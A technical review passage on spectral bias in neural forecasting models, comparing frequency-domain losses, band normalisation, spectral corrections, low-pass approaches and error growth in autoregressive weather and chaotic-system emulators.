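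In *TimeSynth*, Haque, Goudar and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about linear models. They generated clean signals with settings fitted to pulse and heart recordings, and used 70 for training, 10 for validation and 20 for testing. One family of signals added a slow drift to a sine wave, and the other two varied the timing of one or two waves. The main cycles lasted roughly 7 to 15 steps. Twelve models received 50 steps and forecast 100.

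The mean absolute error was 0.011 for the best model, a convolutional network called MICN, and 0.027 for PatchTST. The three linear models, including DLinear, had errors between 0.079 and 0.089, and their forecasts often collapsed to a simple oscillation or to the average. Autoformer did no better, with an error of 0.089.

DLinear can be nearly perfect in SynTSBench and poor in TimeSynth because the tasks differ. In SynTSBench it trains and tests on one signal, so a single set of weights is enough. In TimeSynth every signal has its own frequency, so the weight 2cos(2πf) in the rule for a sine wave differs between signals. A linear map from 50 values can be exact for at most 25 frequencies, fewer than the number of training signals. A nonlinear model can estimate the frequency from the window and use it to continue the wave.

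Under squared error, a linear model has to compromise by predicting a weak or average wave, so its forecast is smooth even though the input window determines the future. This cause is architectural but unrelated to attention or patches. PatchTST, with patches of 15 steps, preserved cycles shorter than a patch and had almost no error in the main frequency.

TimeSynth measures frequency error only at the strongest peak in the spectrum, so a forecast of a two-wave signal could omit the weaker wave and still have zero frequency error. Haque and colleagues also tested the models on frequencies outside the training range. Errors grew with distance from that range, whether the new waves were slower or faster, which again gives little support to a general preference for slow waves.

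Autoformer often fails on the clean signals of SynTSBench and TimeSynth, but it clearly beat R-Linear in Janssen and colleagues' five-to-six-hour band. Linear models fail when the frequencies vary or training is short, and SegRNN fails when there are many waves. The error does not rise with temporal frequency as such in any of the three benchmarks. None of them varies the energies of slow and fast waves within one signal and then measures the error on each wave separately, so the evidence for the energy explanation comes from other experiments.

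### Why two experiments found opposite orders

The most direct evidence on energy seems contradictory. In the curve fitting of Sun and colleagues, the slow wave came first although it was the weakest, while the Transformer of Piao and colleagues learned the strongest wave first. (One sentence in *Fredformer* swaps the labels of its two series, but the description of the results is clear.)

The inputs differ: a position in Sun and colleagues' experiment, past values in Piao and colleagues'. Theory predicts that this difference alone can reverse the order, even for a single series. Take the curve that Sun and colleagues used,

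y = sin x + 2 sin 2x + 3 sin 3x.

| Input | What sets the speed | Time to learn sin 3x, relative to sin x |
|---|---|---|
| Position on a circle, wide two-layer ReLU network | Frequency of the wave | 20 times as long |
| Long window of past values, linear forecaster | Energy of the wave | One ninth as long |

The eigenvalues on the circle give the factor of 20, and the ninefold difference in variance gives the factor of one ninth. The two results are therefore compatible. Sun and colleagues' result concerns frequency in input space, while Piao and colleagues' result concerns the energy of temporal frequencies.

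The experiments also used different networks, so the inputs may not be the only reason for the reversal. Training one network on the same series twice, once with time as the input and once with past values, would show whether the inputs alone cause it. The version with past values is the relevant one for forecasting, unless the model receives little besides the date and hour.

*Frequency-Constrained Learning for Long-Term Forecasting* (2025) reports the opposite bias, in which forecasters overfit short-term fluctuations and under-represent slow cycles. It cites Rahaman and colleagues as showing that networks prioritise high frequencies when the inputs lie on a complicated surface, but in their experiment with flower-shaped curves the usual bias weakened without reversing. Forecasters could still overfit the fast band, and comparing training and test errors would reveal this.

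### A procedure for real data

Real series have no known perfect forecast, but three measurements can narrow down the cause of a weak fast band.

The first test measures the error in each frequency band, relative to the true amplitude, on both the training and test windows. If the error is large on the training windows, the model has not fitted the band. If it is small on the training windows but large on the test windows, the model has fitted something that did not generalize.

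The next step is to train for much longer without early stopping and record both errors after each epoch. A flat error can be misleading, because a component with very little energy may improve too slowly to notice. For a linear forecaster, ordinary least squares directly gives the solution that infinitely long training would reach.

The third measurement estimates how much of the band can be predicted from the past. Let g be the forecast's amplitude in the band as a share of the true amplitude, and let c be the correlation between forecast and truth there. As with the weather models, the squared error is lowest when g = c. The error is then 1 − c² of the band's energy. If g is well below c, amplifying the band would reduce the error, so squared error cannot be the reason the forecast is weak. If g and c are both low, the model may have reached the limit of what is predictable, or it may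 have missed something. Comparing it with a simple baseline, such as a copy of the previous day or week, can help to tell which.

Suppose the model has g = c = 0.2 for the ripple, which gives an error of 0.96 as a fraction of the ripple's energy. If the copied values correlate 0.9 with the truth, scaling them by 0.9 gives an error of 0.19, so avoidable error makes up at least 77% of the ripple's energy. If the simple rule fails, that doesn't show the error is unavoidable, because the pattern may still be predictable in some other way.

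| Fast-band error on training windows | On test windows | With longer training | Simple competitor | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Both fall | Better | Training stopped too early |
| Large | Large | Neither falls | Much better | Architecture, including normalisation |
| Large | Large | Training error falls, test error rises | No better | Little predictable content; squared error keeps the forecast smooth |
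| Small | Large | Test error stays high | Either | Overfitting, or a change in the series |

If training stopped too early, equalising the energies of the inputs can show why the model was fitting slowly. *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* does this with a rescaled cosine transform. If the model then fits much faster, that would suggest unequal energy was the cause. If it is still slow, a complicated relationship between past and future values would be the more likely explanation. If architecture is the likely cause, the next step is to retrain with shorter patches or without normalisation.

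The simulated series in SynTSBench show why the third measurement matters. Tan and colleagues built them from known components, so they could calculate the lowest achievable error by forecasting the regular part exactly and the random part by its expected value. For simulated network traffic with random bursts, the best model had an MSE of 0.864 against a minimum of 0.812, so about 6% of its error was avoidable. For simulated retail sales, the best model had an MSE of 0.401 against a minimum of 0.271, so about a third of its error was avoidable. From the models' MSEs alone, the traffic forecast would seem to have more room for improvement.

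Published studies of the bias usually leave out at least one of these checks. SynTSBench has exact limits but does not report errors by frequency band. Piao and colleagues followed each wave through 50 epochs, but did not continue until the weak one appeared or clearly stopped improving. Sun and colleagues' table of ten forecasters on real data lacks both a comparison of training and test errors by band and an estimate of predictability.

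Those omissions affect how Sun and colleagues explain TimesNet, the one model with almost no error in the high band. They write that it overfits high-frequency signals. If its error of 0.05 was measured on test windows, the low value indicates that the model did not overfit. If it was measured on training windows, only the matching test error could show whether the model fits new data as well.

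## Whether restoring fast components makes forecasts more accurate

The 3-hour ripple accounts for so little of the variance in the invented load series that restoring it perfectly would improve a forecast's overall score only slightly. Restoring it with the wrong timing could make the score worse. Researchers disagree about how much of the fast variation in real series is worth restoring.

Researchers disagree about whether fast components contain usable signal, and both sides report better benchmark scores. Some think models miss this signal, and have proposed new losses, new ways to prepare the inputs, and corrections to finished forecasts. Others regard fast components as mostly noise and build forecasters that discard them or handle them separately.

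### Squared error is the same in time and frequency

The most direct remedy is to compare the forecast with the truth at each frequency instead of at each hour. With squared error, this changes nothing. If we divide the DFT by √N, Parseval's theorem gives

Σ |F(k) − F̂(k)|² = Σ (y(n) − ŷ(n))²,

where F and F̂ are the transforms of the true future y and the forecast ŷ. The two sums are equal for every possible forecast, so they have the same gradients and training proceeds exactly as before. If a loss on Fourier coefficients improves a forecaster, the gain must come from something else, such as unequal weights or a different measure of error.

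Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *FreDF*, use absolute error. Their loss is

α · Σ |F(k) − F̂(k)| + (1 − α) · Σ (y(n) − ŷ(n))²,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. They justify the transform by pointing out that neighbouring future values are correlated, while squared error scores each one separately. In a weather dataset, about 37.5% of the pairs of future steps had a partial correlation above 0.3, whereas only 3.6% of the pairs of Fourier coefficients had one above 0.1. (These figures account for only the last observed value. The correlations might be weaker given the whole lookback window.)

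Removing the correlations is not enough by itself, because the equality above holds whether or not the values are correlated. Suppose the unpredictable part of the future is normally distributed, with variance S(k) at frequency k. The negative log-likelihood, which is the loss that Wang and colleagues take as the correct one, is then approximately

Σ |F(k) − F̂(k)|² / S(k),

apart from constants. The division by S(k) is what distinguishes it from ordinary squared error. Absolute error lies between the two, as a simple case shows. Let the typical error be 10 MW on a slow component and 1 MW on a fast one. Up to a constant factor, each loss pulls on the two components as follows:

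| Loss | Pull on the slow component | Pull on the fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 10 | 1 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error divided by S(k) | 0.1 | 1 |

The conditional mean is the best forecast under squared error with any fixed, positive weights. The bias that Wang and colleagues attribute to ordinary squared error is therefore not a bias in the forecast that minimizes it. The weights matter when a model cannot reach the conditional mean, because they determine which errors training reduces first and which remain.

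When the future is uncertain, using absolute error instead of squared error changes the ideal forecast. For the ripple with one hour of timing uncertainty, an amplitude of 0.22 MW minimises expected squared error, while about 0.44 MW minimises expected absolute error on the Fourier coefficient. The larger ripple has an expected squared error of about 2.00 MW² instead of 1.98, so the forecast varies more without being more accurate by that measure.

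### Where the gain from FreDF comes from

Wang and colleagues added their loss to iTransformer and averaged the results over horizons of 96 to 720 steps. The MSE fell from 0.415 to 0.392 on ETTm1, the electricity transformer data sampled every 15 minutes, and from 0.281 to 0.254 on the weather data. On Traffic it fell only from 0.428 to 0.421. Using the frequency part of the loss alone worked almost as well as combining it with squared error.

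That comparison changes both the type of error, from squared to absolute, and the domain, from time to frequency. Another of their experiments helps separate the effects of these changes. They applied the Fourier transform across the variables at each time step, so that it mixed, for example, the seven measurements from an electricity transformer. The resulting coefficients contain no information about fast or slow variation in time.

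| Direction of the transform | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across time | 2.6% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| Across variables | 0.9% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| Both | 3.9% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

The percentages are reductions in MSE. On ETTm1 and Electricity, applying the transform across variables achieved most of the gain of applying it across time. Legendre polynomials, which are smooth curves rather than waves, worked about as well as Fourier components. The loss also helped fill gaps in series, even though missing values disrupt the meaning of each frequency. Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefit does not depend on what the Fourier transform means physically. It is therefore hard to attribute most of the benefit to recovering fast components.

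In the examples shown from ETTm2, forecasts made with the new loss follow fast variation better than those made without it. But the plots of the spectrum include only the first 24 frequencies of a 336-step forecast, which are cycles of about three and a half hours or longer and make up the slowest seventh of the spectrum. The forecasts made without the new loss also contained small irregular wiggles, so they already had some fast variation, though of the wrong kind.

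In the *FreDF* preprint, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested amplitude and phase separately. When the loss compared only amplitudes, the MSE on ETTh1 was 0.730, much worse than the 0.449 from ordinary training. Comparing only phases gave 0.475, and comparing both gave 0.437. A forecaster that learns each wave's strength but not where its peaks fall incurs the double penalty.

### Giving fast peaks more weight

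FreLE, the method of Sun and colleagues, also uses absolute error on Fourier coefficients, and adds explicit weights. Its steps are:

1. Take the DFT of the true future.
2. Look for local peaks, meaning frequencies whose amplitude is the largest within a window of width d.
3. Multiply the coefficient at each peak by k/η, where k is its frequency and η is a constant.
4. Average the absolute differences between these coefficients and those of the forecast.
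5. Combine the result with the mean absolute error in time, giving the frequency part a weight of δ.

In the load series, the swing at k = 4 and the ripple at k = 32 are both peaks. The ripple's multiplier is eight times the swing's, so an error of a given size should count eight times as much on the ripple as on the swing.

As printed, however, the algorithm rescales only the true coefficients, not the forecast coefficients. With η = 16, the frequency part of the loss would therefore push the forecast toward a swing of 5 MW instead of 20 and a ripple of 4 MW instead of 2, while the time part would push it toward the true values. The method makes more sense if it rescales both sets of coefficients in the same way, which changes the weights but not the target.

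Sun and colleagues applied FreLE to DLinear. The average MSE fell from 0.403 to 0.386 on ETTm1 and from 0.456 to 0.434 on ETTh1, or by 4 to 5%. It fell much further on ETTm2, from 0.350 to 0.278. An ablation, which removes one part of a method to see what it contributes, shows the effect of the peak weights:

| Dataset | DLinear | FreLE without peak weights | Full FreLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm2 | 0.350 | 0.293 | 0.278 |
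| Electricity | 0.212 | 0.197 | 0.175 |
| Weather | 0.265 | 0.254 | 0.247 |

Most of the gain on ETTm2 and Weather, and about two fifths of the gain on Electricity, came before the peak weights were added. Adding the weights improved the scores on all three datasets. This is stronger evidence for the first camp than FreDF's results, because the weights specifically favour fast peaks. But the scores combine all frequencies, so they do not show whether forecasts of the high band improved.

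Sun and colleagues also varied δ on ETTm1 and Electricity. The results were worst at δ = 0, where only absolute error in time remains, and generally best at δ = 0.3. Absolute error in time therefore cannot account for the whole gain.

Weighting the loss can speed up slow learning only to a limited extent. If a linear forecaster trained by plain gradient descent gives the ripple 100 times the weight of the swing in a squared loss, it learns its response to the ripple 100 times faster at the same step size. But the fast part of its output also reacts 100 times as strongly to the slow swing in the inputs, so the largest stable step size shrinks by a factor of 100. The weights therefore help only if the original step size was well below its limit. Rescaling the inputs removes the imbalance between the ripple and the swing.

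### Normalising each band before attention

Fredformer, a forecasting model by Piao and colleagues, takes the DFT of the lookback window, splits the spectrum into bands, and normalises the bands so that they all have the same maximum value. A Transformer then processes each band separately, with attention across the variables. A final linear layer combines the bands, and an inverse DFT turns the result into a forecast.

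When each band is eight frequencies wide, the swing and the ripple in the load series fall into different bands. The swing is ten times as strong as the ripple before normalisation and equally strong afterwards. Piao and colleagues point out that normalising patches of time steps would not even out the two, because it rescales all the frequencies in a patch by the same factor.

Band width also affects accuracy, since a weak component that shares a band with a strong one remains weak. On ETTh1, the average MSE rose from 0.417 with bands of 8 frequencies to 0.425 with 16, 0.440 with 32, and 0.449 with the whole spectrum as one band.

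Piao and colleagues also followed four medium and fast components of ETTh1 during training. Fredformer's relative error fell steadily on all four, although it stayed fairly large on one. iTransformer partly learned two and did not learn the others. PatchTST suddenly improved on two components near the end of training, which suggests it might have recovered more with additional epochs. This is only one example, but the error on specific fast components that continued from the past into the future is the right thing to measure.

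The effect on overall accuracy was small. Fredformer had the lowest average MSE on seven of eight datasets, and its lead over the next-best model ranged from 0.7% to 4.7%. On ETTm1, its MSE was 0.384, compared with 0.387 for PatchTST. The exception was Traffic, where its MSE was 0.431, compared with 0.428 for iTransformer.

Removing the division into normalised bands raised Fredformer's MSE on ETTm1 to 0.539, which is worse than ten of the eleven competing models, including DLinear at 0.403. The rest of Fredformer evidently does not work without the bands, so this large increase in error is weak evidence of how much normalisation would help a sound forecaster.

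### Correcting a finished forecast

*Future-distilled Spectral Enhancement* corrects the output of a forecaster whose weights are frozen after training. Bai and colleagues then train two more networks, a teacher that turns the spectrum of the true future into a list of features and a student that learns to produce similar features from the past alone. A small correction network uses the student's features to adjust the spectrum of the original forecast. The method uses the teacher only during training, so it does not need the true future to make a forecast.

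The correction at each frequency cannot exceed half the amplitude already in the forecast. If the forecast contains 0.2 MW of the 2 MW ripple, the method can raise it to at most 0.3 MW, and if the ripple is missing, the method cannot restore it. The method is therefore suited to waves that are only somewhat too weak in the forecast. It can also shift a wave's timing by at most a twelfth of a cycle, which is 15 minutes for the ripple.

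Without the cap, however, the correction made DLinear's forecasts on ETTh1 less accurate. Their average MSE was 0.459, compared with 0.430 with the cap and 0.439 with no correction. Training the correction network without a teacher also made DLinear less accurate on all four datasets in the ablation. Since a correction can so easily make forecasts worse, the missing fast content must be difficult to predict from the past.

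This study measures the high band before and after treatment, which makes it especially useful here. The table gives the reduction in squared error for DLinear at a 96-step horizon:

| Dataset | High-band error | Overall MSE |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 4.0% lower | 2.1% lower |
| ETTm1 | 6.8% lower | No change |
| Electricity | 5.0% lower | 2.1% lower |
| Traffic | 3.0% lower | 0.5% higher |

Predicting the fast components more accurately did not always improve the forecast as a whole. High-band error fell on all four datasets, but only by a few per cent, and on two of them overall accuracy did not improve. If the high-band and overall figures for Traffic come from the same forecasts, the error at lower frequencies must have risen by slightly more than the high-band error fell.

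Gains were larger for some other models. The MSE of TimesNet on Traffic, for example, fell by 35%, from 0.620 to 0.404. However, the student receives the whole lookback window, so it can also supply information about slow components that TimesNet did not use, and the reduction could come from any part of the spectrum.

In a few cases the correction made forecasts less accurate. For example, it raised TimeMixer's MSE on ETTh2 by 5.4%. Bai and colleagues suggest that strong forecasters leave little predictable error to correct. If so, the best correction would be none, so the correction network must have learned patterns that did not carry over to new data.

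Correction networks also reduced the average MSE of two foundation models, MOIRAI and TimesFM, on ETTh1 and ETTh2 by 5 to 12%. The correction networks had trained on these datasets but the foundation models had not, so part of the gain may come from adaptation to the data.

### The case for ignoring fast content

The second camp can cite FITS, which discards the high-frequency Fourier coefficients of its input and still had the lowest MSE of the ten forecasters on ETTh2. *LoFT-LLM* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that discarding them also makes the model small enough for simple devices.

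A forecaster can gain by ignoring a fast component even if the component is partly predictable. Every weight that a model estimates from noisy data contains some error, and these errors add up. For a linear forecaster trained by least squares, the extra expected squared error is roughly

σ² · p / n,

where σ² is the variance of the unpredictable part, p is the number of weights behind each forecast value, and n is the number of independent training windows. Suppose the load series also contains noise with a variance of 50 MW². Using the upper half of the spectrum adds about 48 weights for each forecast hour. With 1,000 training windows this costs about 2.4 MW², more than the 2 MW² gained by forecasting the ripple. With 10,000 windows it costs only 0.24 MW², and the ripple is worth keeping.

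The same fast components can therefore improve forecasts when the dataset is large and worsen them when it is small. A model could also keep the one frequency that contains the ripple and drop the others, which would add about 0.1 MW² of squared error with 1,000 windows. Discarding the whole band is crude, but it suits cases where nobody knows which fast components are regular.

LoFT-LLM is designed for small datasets. You et al. argue that fast content is largely noise and anomalies that hide the slow patterns. They first remove the fast content from the targets and train a network to forecast the slow part. They then freeze this network and train a second one on the fast part of the input to predict what the first one missed. Finally, a large language model adjusts the combined forecast using background information, such as page views and yields for an investment fund.

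The method is less extreme than the argument for it, because a separate network still forecasts the fast part. You et al. report better results than existing methods on financial and energy data. But the language model has information that a purely numerical forecaster lacks, so the overall improvement does not show that the fast content was noise.

LoFT-LLM also borrows the absolute Fourier loss from FreDF, saying that it encourages accurate slow components because these form the clearest peaks in the spectrum. Wang and colleagues give the opposite reason, that it helps a forecaster capture fast components. Absolute error gives components with small errors more relative influence than squared error does. In most series those are the fast components, so Wang and colleagues better describe which components the loss favors. LoFT-LLM emphasizes slow components because of its low-pass filter,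 not its loss.

### Deleting one band at a time

In *Not All Frequencies Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether removing fast content from the inputs always improves forecasts, as it would if that content were always noise. They used a standard Transformer that forecast 96 steps from the previous 96. They divided the spectrum of the training inputs into thirds, deleted one third at a time, and trained a separate model for each case.

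The results differed by dataset. On ETTm1, removing the fastest third made the forecast more accurate, while removing either of the other thirds made it less accurate. On ETTm2, removing the slowest third improved the forecast. On ETTh2, removing any third helped, and removing the fastest helped most. On weather data, the best third to remove depended on the forecast horizon.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no band is noise in every dataset. This is plausible, but their experiment is weak evidence because they judged the results from plots of individual forecasts. The ETTm2 result is especially odd because the 96 steps cover one day, so the slowest third of the frequencies includes the average level and all cycles longer than about an hour and a half. Training without these removes most of the information needed to forecast, and a better forecast in one plot may be luck.

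The choice of model is another reason for doubt, because the same kind of Transformer had by far the highest MSE on ETTh2 in the comparison of ten forecasters. Almost any restriction might improve a model that forecasts so poorly. If deleting each band helps, the model is probably overfitting less, so the improvement does not show that every band is noise.

### Learning the fast filter

Alsree, Roberts and Zohren (2026), in *Wavelet-Energy-Driven Dynamic Patching for Time Series Forecasting*, ran a better-controlled test of whether a model benefits from adapting how it handles fast variation. They used a wavelet transform, which passes a series through two short filters, one that keeps the slow part and one that keeps the fast detail. Repeating this step on the slow part yields several bands, each of which preserves the timing of its fluctuations.

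Alsree and colleagues' forecaster divides the lookback window into short stretches and finds the strongest detail band in each. It merges neighbouring stretches with the same strongest band, so the patches are long where the series behaves steadily and short where it changes. A Transformer then receives these patches, along with a summary of each band. Alsree and colleagues could freeze the wavelet filters at standard values or let training change them, without changing the rest of the design.

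With frozen filters, the model beat a version with fixed patches on eight of nine datasets, by 1.5 to 7.8%, but was 1.2% worse on Traffic. Learning the filters improved the results further on only three datasets and made the Traffic result another 2.7% worse.

How much the fast filter changes during training is a poor guide to whether restoring fast components will improve accuracy. If forecasting models were failing to use these components because their filters suited them badly, accuracy should improve where training changed the fast filter most. Two of the three datasets where accuracy improved fit this pattern. They have short sampling intervals, and their fast filters changed over the first few epochs before settling. But the largest gain was on hourly Electricity data, and none of the measures that Alsree and colleagues examined could explain it.

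The exact position of the patch boundaries did not matter either, although patches of varying length did better than a uniform grid in 27 of 36 settings. Separating a series into bands seems to help mostly for reasons other than restoring its fast components.

### Gains compared with ordinary variation

A gain of 1 or 2% means little if the same model varies by that much from one training run to the next. Bai and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. For DLinear, the average gain exceeded one standard deviation on ETTh1 but not on ETTm1, Electricity or Traffic:

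| Dataset | Reduction in average MSE | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| ETTm1 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Electricity | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Traffic | 0.000 | 0.010 |

Results were better for TimesNet, iTransformer, TimeMixer and PatchTST, where the gain exceeded one standard deviation in 11 of 16 cases on the four ETT datasets. On Electricity and Traffic, the gain was that large in 4 of 12 cases across all six forecasters. The correction may improve every run by a similar amount even when scores vary between runs, so a better test would measure how much it changes the score within each run.

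Fredformer's lead over PatchTST on ETTm1 was 0.003. The corrected PatchTST forecasts of Bai and colleagues varied on that dataset with a standard deviation of 0.018, so a lead of that size could easily disappear in another run.

The differences between papers are even larger. Each pair of numbers below is the average MSE before and after treatment. All three studies report a lookback window of 96 steps and average over the same four horizons.

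| Remedy and forecaster | ETTm1 | ETTh1 | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreDF loss, iTransformer | 0.415 → 0.392 | 0.449 → 0.437 | 0.176 → 0.170 | 0.428 → 0.421 |
| Spectral correction, iTransformer | 0.407 → 0.369 | 0.445 → 0.421 | 0.161 → 0.152 | 0.428 → 0.413 |
| FreLE, DLinear | 0.403 → 0.386 | 0.456 → 0.434 | 0.212 → 0.175 | 0.625 → 0.436 |
| Spectral correction, DLinear | 0.359 → 0.355 | 0.439 → 0.430 | 0.167 → 0.164 | 0.435 → 0.435 |

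FreLE appears to improve DLinear on Traffic by 30%, but the untreated DLinear of Bai and colleagues scored 0.435 there, about the same as DLinear with FreLE. On ETTm1 and Electricity, their untreated DLinear was more accurate than the one with FreLE. The two studies must differ in some other part of the set-up, and that difference has a greater effect than FreLE.

Sun and colleagues' average scores for untreated DLinear also match those in *Fredformer* to three decimal places on several datasets. Separate training runs are unlikely to agree so closely, so both papers probably took the scores from the same earlier source. If so, part of FreLE's gain may come from differences in training unrelated to the loss. A fair comparison would train DLinear with and without FreLE using the same code, settings and seeds.

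### Spikes and average error

Average error can also hide improvements that matter to users. Suppose the load contains a predictable one-hour spike of 40 MW every 30 days. Missing it adds 40²/720, or about 2.2 MW², to the mean squared error. Underestimating the daily swing by 2 MW adds 2 MW². These errors are almost equal by this measure, but only the first could leave a grid operator without enough power.

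The right forecast also depends on how much each kind of error costs. In the earlier example, where a spike of height 10 will occur in one of the next five hours, each unit of shortage might cost nine times as much as a unit of surplus.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in every hour | 80 | 80 |
| Nothing | 100 | 90 |
| 10 in one chosen hour | 160 | 80 |
| 10 in every hour | 400 | 40 |

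The forecast with the worst squared error costs the least to act on. It unrealistically predicts five spikes when only one will occur, but an operator who follows it will keep power in reserve for all five hours.

A useful test has to count false alarms as well as misses. If it scored only the hours that contained a spike, a model that forecast a spike in every hour would get a perfect score. The test should also check the height of a peak separately from its timing.

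Most benchmark tables report only mean squared and mean absolute error, and even these two can move in opposite directions. When Bai and colleagues corrected TimesFM on ETTh1, the squared error fell by 7% but the absolute error rose by nearly 5%.

Some training losses reward a forecast for having the right shape even if its peaks are slightly early or late. Wang and colleagues trained iTransformer with FreDF and with two of these losses, Dilate and DPP. On ETTm1 the average MSE was 0.392 with FreDF, 0.859 with Dilate and 0.907 with DPP, so the two shape losses are a poor choice for minimising squared error. These results don't show whether the shape losses produced more useful peaks, because the double penalty makes squared error a poor measure of that.

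Retraining the weather model GraphCast with the modified weather loss mainly improved its forecasts of tropical cyclone intensity. A benchmark based on the error of its average forecast would not have shown most of this improvement.

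## When forecasts are fed back into the model

Fast components that hardly affect a single forecast can matter much more in what forecasters call a roll-out, where a model uses its own forecasts as inputs. With GraphCast's six-hour steps, a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and a two-year forecast takes 2,920. The model soon works entirely from its own output.

### How a small error grows

Suppose a model of the load series predicts one hour ahead, and each step adds an error of 0.01 MW, which is 1/2,000 of the daily swing. The outcome depends on the factor *a* by which each step multiplies the error already in the input. If *a* stays constant and the new errors all point the same way, the total after k steps is

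0.01 · (a^k − 1) / (a − 1) MW,

or 0.01k when a = 1. After 100 steps:

| Factor per step | What remains of the first error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.3 MW | 26 MW |
| 1.00 | 0.01 MW | 1 MW |
| 0.95 | 0.00006 MW | 0.2 MW |

With a factor of 1.05, the error ends up larger than the swing, while with 0.95 it levels off at a harmless size. A one-step accuracy test would show the same 0.01 MW error in all three cases.

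Losses in the signal compound in the same way. If the model's gain for the 3-hour ripple is 0.99 per step, the loss is too small to notice in a one-hour forecast, but only 37% of the ripple is left after 100 steps.

In this example, an error in the ripple stays in the ripple. In the atmosphere it spreads, because the equations of fluid motion multiply one quantity by another, and multiplying two waves creates new ones:

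cos(30x) · cos(32x) = ½ cos(2x) + ½ cos(62x).

Two fine waves, with 30 and 32 cycles around the globe, interact to produce a broad wave with two cycles. If a model gets the 32-cycle wave wrong, the broad wave will be wrong at the next step, and the model will use it as input for the step after that. Errors in features too weak to affect the score can reach the large-scale flow this way.

### Spectral bias as the cause of instability

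In *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023) use this mechanism to explain the instability of learned weather models in general, which they attribute to spectral bias. The models they examined had the wrong fine-scale spectrum from the first step, even when their forecasts were highly accurate. In their account, a model with too little fine-scale energy stays bounded but drifts into an unrealistic climate, while one with too much blows up.

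This is a loose use of the term, since spectral bias normally leaves fast components too weak. They also call the cause universal, but concede that GraphCast's spectral error appears constant during a roll-out and that its instability may have a different cause.

Their remedy, FouRKS, has three parts. They tested how each part affects a small convolutional network, using a simplified two-layer model of the mid-latitude atmosphere as the test system.

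- A spectral regulariser adds a penalty to the training loss for errors in the amplitudes of fine waves.
- A Runge–Kutta integrator, a standard method for solving differential equations, turns the network's estimate of the rate of change into the next state.
- A spectrum correction retrains the last two layers every two days during the roll-out, so that the fine-scale spectrum matches its average in the training data.

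| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Regulariser only | Correct spectrum after one step, but error grows faster than in the plain network |
| Integrator only | Slower error growth for about 30 days, unphysical by day 60 |
| Regulariser and integrator | Stable for about 30 days, unphysical by day 60 |
| All three | Error bounded for 200 days |

The full method also ran for 300,000 days with realistic averages, and for ten years on coarse weather data with three variables.

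The first row tests the claim most directly and goes against the simple version. The regulariser removed the spectral error from a single step, yet the roll-out got worse. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say the reason is unclear. One possibility is that the regulariser compares amplitudes but not phases, so the network may produce fine waves at full strength in the wrong places, incur the double penalty and feed the result back in. The third part worked, but that doesn't settle the cause either, because a correction that keeps resetting the spectrum would remove surplus energy wherever it came from.

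### Errors added and errors amplified

Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, separated the two quantities in the load example: the error that each step adds and the factor by which it multiplies earlier errors. (This is a separate paper from the Poisson study.) If e(t) is the error in the current state, the error one step later is approximately

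e(t + Δt) = ε(t) + J e(t).

Here ε is the error the model would make from a perfect input, and J is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entries give the change in each output value when one input value changes slightly. The size of J's largest eigenvalue plays the role of *a*. The neural tangent kernel instead describes sensitivity to the weights.

The analysis covers 29 models of a single system, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation:

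∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x + ∂²u/∂x² + ∂⁴u/∂x⁴ = 0.

This equation describes a chaotic wave pattern along a line. The second-derivative term makes broad waves grow, the fourth-derivative term damps fine ones, and the product u ∂u/∂x transfers energy between them.

Two of the models predicted the next state directly. Their largest eigenvalues were 1.049 and 1.062, which would multiply an error by about 120 and 410 over 100 steps. Both lost all accuracy within a few tens to a few hundreds of steps. The other 27 predicted the rate of change and used an integrator to take the step. All but one of them had largest eigenvalues between 1.00001 and 1.00034, for a growth of at most 3.5% over 100 steps. The exception, at 1.019, took steps a hundred times as long. For the usual step, the linear part of the equation itself implies a value of 1.00025. (A faithful model of a chaotic system should amplify errors a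 little, because the real system does.)

The integrator helps because the new state is the old one plus a small change, so

J = I + Δt · A,

where A is the Jacobian of the learned rate of change. With Δt = 0.001, the eigenvalues stay near 1 unless A is very large. For the exact equation, A is very large. It damps the finest waves on the grid so strongly that one simple Euler step, which just adds Δt times the rate of change, would multiply them by about −1,070. The learned versions avoid this because they respond far too smoothly to fine waves. Ainslie and colleagues point out that the same smoothness produces the spectral bias. In these models, then, the bias is part of what keeps the roll-out stable.

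To find out where fine-scale errors come from, they also tried to predict the fine-scale error after ten steps for the 24 models with an explicit integrator, which computes each step from the current state. They did this by amplifying the fine-scale part of the one-step error by the same factor as the rest of the error. The predictions matched, so fine-scale error builds up because every step adds more of it, not because the model amplifies fine waves in particular. But ten steps cover only 0.01 units of time, and chaos in this system takes roughly ten units to multiply an error by 2.7. The test is too short to show whether fine-scale errors later spread to broad waves.

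### What the spectral regulariser changes

Ainslie and colleagues trained matching models with and without a spectral regulariser, which here penalised errors in the Fourier transform of the rate of change. These are the results for the Euler integrator:

| Network | Regulariser | Error after 10 steps | Largest eigenvalue | Excess fine-scale amplitude after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | No | 0.00129 | 1.00018 | 10^12.5 |
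| MLP | Yes | 0.00039 | 1.00002 | 10^10.5 |
| Fourier neural operator | No | 0.00011 | 1.00020 | 10^9.8 |
| Fourier neural operator | Yes | 0.00003 | 1.00019 | 10^8.8 |

A Fourier neural operator is a network that does some of its computation on Fourier coefficients. The regulariser cut the short-term error by 70 to 80%, but the finest waves remained at least hundreds of millions of times too strong. Their true amplitudes are almost zero, so even a tiny error of similar size at every wavelength is much larger than they are. The regulariser had no consistent effect on the largest eigenvalue, which rose from 1.00018 to 1.00030 in an MLP with another integrator.

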